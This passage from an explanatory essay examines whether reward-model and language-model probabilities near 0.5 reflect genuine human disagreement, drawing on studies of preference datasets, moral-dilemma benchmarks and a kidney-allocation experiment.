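The choice of training stories probably explains part of this. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a long story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed, so the best output for every long training story was a probability close to 1. For the short stories, they avoided asking for stories on divisive topics such as mercy killing. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs right answers, but it leaves out the contested items a model would need to train on for its maximum softmax probability (MSP) to reflect disagreement.

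The contested stories were therefore also unfamiliar, and the test can't separate the two effects. RoBERTa-large's 69% might partly reflect stories of a kind that the filter had removed. The results also don't show how well a model trained on the votes themselves would do.

### Learning from comparisons

People often judge AI systems by comparison. A developer shows them two responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two rewards into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

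P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is a softmax over two classes, with the rewards as logits. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the probability that A is preferred is 73%. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, with the response that people chose as the label.

ETHICS has a task that uses the same loss. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on experiences that people had ranked by how pleasant they were, after discarding those with substantial disagreement. The paper prints some of the resulting scores, and the formula converts them into probabilities:

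| Preferred option | Other option | Scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning $100,000 | Winning $101,000 | 15.2 and 14.9 | 57% |
| "My cup is half full" | "My cup is half empty" | 0.2 and −1.7 | 87% |
| Diverting a train so that it hits one person and not three | Leaving it on course | −4.6 and −7.9 | 96% |

The probability is closest to even for the two prizes, although nobody would dispute their order, and the model gets that order wrong. It is most one-sided for the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues picked these examples partly to show the model's oddities, so they don't indicate how often this happens.

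### What a probability near 0.5 can mean

Suppose the hospital trains a reward model on comparisons between proposals, and it gives a probability of 50% to each of these pairs:

- two wordings of the same notice about visiting hours
- leaving the transplant list alone, or moving people who have never smoked up it
- two designs for a ventilation system, a subject missing from the training data

People care little about which notice the hospital puts up. They care a great deal about the transplant list, but they are evenly divided. Every engineer might prefer the same ventilation design, but the model has no information about the ventilation. The hospital should pick either notice, consult the public about the list and ask an engineer about the ventilation. A probability threshold would treat all three pairs the same way.

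*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for uncertainty in reward models, explains that the Bradley–Terry model assumes each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in how people compare responses. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the reward is only epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. The reward therefore can't show that readers are evenly split between liking and disliking a response.

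For example, a joke and a plain answer might each win half their comparisons against a second plain answer. All three then get the same reward, even if readers either love or hate the joke and hardly notice any difference between the plain answers.

Energy doesn't help, because training fixes only the difference between the two rewards. The earlier objection about adding a constant to every logit is more serious here. People only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ for every prompt without changing the loss, and an energy threshold has no fixed zero. Some reward models learn from ratings on a fixed scale, which does set a zero, but even then the energy would mainly indicate how good the better response is.

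### How often preferences diverge, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual judgements behind two preference datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response on a scale of 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's creators had removed the samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

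A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

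| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements come from differences between people rather than annotator carelessness, but most are not moral disputes. If a trigger caught every diverging pair, the model would often interrupt users to ask how long an answer should be.

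### Looking for disputes near 0.5

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama 3 8B, either on the majority's choice or on every annotator's choice. They then tested whether a small gap between the two rewards picked out pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They also tested two larger, ready-made reward models, and several models that predict a distribution of rewards:

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
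|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, every annotator | 43.8% | 48.9% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 49.4% | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 40.0% | – |
| Average and variance, older method | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Average and variance, new method | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| Distribution over ratings | – | 64.8% |

The first four models did no better than guessing. An AUROC below 50% means disputed pairs tended to get slightly larger gaps than the others.

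Ties may be part of the reason. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotator's labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 67% when annotators agreed on a winner, and 58% when most called the pair a tie. So the probabilities nearest 0.5 tend to go to pairs where annotators have no strong preference.

Training on every annotator's choice made almost no difference, although soft labels usually helped with photographs. The Bradley–Terry loss uses which option each annotator preferred, but not how strongly. If two annotators prefer A and two prefer B, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 50%, whether their preferences are strong or slight.

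### Giving each response a range of rewards

Zhang and colleagues' new method predicts an average reward and a variance for each response. The difference between two responses then follows a bell curve, and areas under the curve give the probability of each label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is zero:

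| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give 50% in both cases. The new method can tell them apart because it trains on the strength of each annotator's preference.

The researchers looked for disputes by taking the gap between the two average rewards and subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result signals a dispute. They chose the multiple using 500 labelled examples, so an operator would need some pairs with known disagreement to set that multiple.

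The last model in the results table predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, then multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. The score is 0.25 if the model predicts an even split between 1 and 5, and zero if it predicts that every annotator would choose 3.

These models predicted which response people preferred about as well as the Bradley–Terry models did, so they could detect disputes with little loss of accuracy. The older method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse, predicting the preferred response only 53.3% of the time on MultiPref. Even with an AUROC of 64.8%, a trigger would miss many disputes and raise many false alarms.

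A weak score can still help choose what to look at first. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to language models, and read the 50 it predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were unclear requests. They didn't report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark, so it is hard to judge how much the ranking helped.

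All these methods need datasets that keep individual judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four usable public ones, the largest with about 40,000 comparisons.

### When opinions have two peaks

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent a public that divides into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its model turns random noise into a reward over ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this gives 32 rewards by default, which can form any number of clusters.

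Wang and colleagues compared these clusters with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the rewards split into separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. The share rose to 55.5% when the ratings differed by two or more points, and to 63.2% when some annotators gave low ratings and others gave high ones.

The trend is clear, but a trigger based on it would make many mistakes. Calling in a person whenever the rewards split would catch 63.2% of the polarised responses, but also 37.6% of those on which people roughly agreed. That equates to an AUROC of about 63%, similar to the best result from Zhang and colleagues, although they tested pairs rather than single responses. About 43% of the responses had ratings that differed by at least two points, so only about 53% of the responses the trigger referred would be in that group.

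The same model's rewards were better at flagging its mistakes. For each pair, Wang and colleagues computed how often one response's sampled rewards exceeded the other's, and set aside the 30% of pairs where that frequency was closest to half. On the RMB benchmark, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. A nearly even split was a useful sign that the model might not match the recorded preference, much as a low MSP is a useful sign that a photograph might be misclassified.

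### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to compare responses because it is cheaper than asking people. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used judging prompt that allows ties, and measured how often the judge named a winner:

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
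| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge called a tie more often when people agreed on a tie. When people strongly disagreed, it named a winner at least as often as when they agreed. The experiment measured only the judge's verdicts, so we don't know whether the underlying probabilities would have indicated uncertainty.

The judge also tended to penalise responses that refused or asked for clarification. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For unclear requests, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify. Training a model on such scores would teach it not to ask for clarification.

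### Decisive models and divided people

Studies of moral dilemmas also tend to count a language model's answers instead of reading its token probabilities, which many providers withhold. At a sampling temperature of 1, the frequency of an answer estimates its probability. At lower temperatures, the frequency overstates the probability of the most likely answer. If a verdict depends on a single token and the only two options have probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at a temperature of 0.4 will produce the more likely one 97% of the time.

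*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave models short scenarios with two possible actions, some clear-cut and some ambiguous, and computed the entropy of the models' choices across several wordings of each question. Most models at the time were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios, which is what an abstention trigger would need.

Newer models are more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times at temperature 1, across three wordings and both orders of the options.

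Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. On 12 of the 20, neither option got more than 70% of the human votes. For the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, this was true of at most 4. A trigger that referred a dilemma to a person whenever the model's top answer had 70% or less would have let these models decide at least 16 of the 20 alone.

Because the models answered at a temperature of 1, these shares are a reasonable estimate of their confidence, averaged over wordings. The study is therefore the closest of the recent ones to a test of the MSP, though an operator would have to pay for 60 answers per case. The human sample was small and consisted mostly of young Europeans. Sauter and Schirmer ran the models in November 2025 with reasoning switched off and found that switching it on made little difference.

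A model that often splits its answers evenly may not be doing so on the dilemmas that divide people. Two small, older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, were near an even split about as often as people were. But when Sauter and Schirmer sorted the dilemmas by whether people favoured one action, favoured the other or were divided, the models matched people on only 30% to 35% of the dilemmas. The researchers attribute the models' indecision to noise.

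### The gap grows as agreement falls

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' verdicts with a much larger set of human judgements. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum that ETHICS drew on, but kept the individual verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. They reworded each story to make it harder for models to recall the original discussion, then asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given.

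They measured the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers with that verdict. For the GPT models, the gap averaged 0.25. It was small when people nearly all agreed and about 0.34 when they were almost evenly split. If the split were exactly even, a gap of 0.34 would mean that a model gave its more common verdict about 84% of the time on average.

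Pooling answers from different models reduced the average gap between the models and people to 0.22, but the gap was still about 0.3 on the most divisive dilemmas. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given age and gender didn't improve on the plain GPT models.

These answers were also sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1, so they carry some information about confidence. But the gap measures how far a model's answers are from the human split, so calculating it requires the human votes. It also doesn't show whether the models were less one-sided on divisive dilemmas than on clear ones, and an abstention trigger depends on that difference.

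### Unstable verdicts

Variation between a model's answers can reveal a different problem. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 Reddit dilemmas and computed the entropy of the verdicts. They checked whether this entropy predicted which verdicts would change when they edited the story without changing the underlying conflict.

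It did, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. These figures come from a stricter analysis that uses separate runs for the entropy and the original verdict. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. Across all 2,939 dilemmas, trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

An operator could use this entropy as an uncertainty score to find verdicts that depend on how someone tells the story, but it measures the model's instability rather than human disagreement. If half the public blames the narrator and a model always does, the model's entropy is zero. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.4, which hides some of their uncertainty. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the dilemmas.

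The prompt strongly affected whether the models gave a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied only the story, 21% of responses assigned no blame either way. When the prompts also told the models to choose a verdict, at most 2% of responses did this.

### Who gets the kidney?

Giving a model an explicit way to abstain may not be enough. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented models and people with pairs of patients who needed the same kidney but differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models.

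The researchers then added a coin flip as an option. People chose it in most scenarios, but the models did so in very few. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models had never chosen to flip a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

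Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because the test compares a model with one person's answer. If each person flipped a coin in a random quarter of the cases, a model that did the same would also miss 75% of the human coin flips, even though it flipped coins at the right overall rate.

The experiment measured only choices, so it doesn't show whether the models' token probabilities were closer to even in cases where people hesitated. Hesitation also differs from disagreement. If half the public always favoured the younger patient and the other half always favoured the one with more dependents, nobody would flip a coin, and a model trained on their decisions would have no examples of abstaining.
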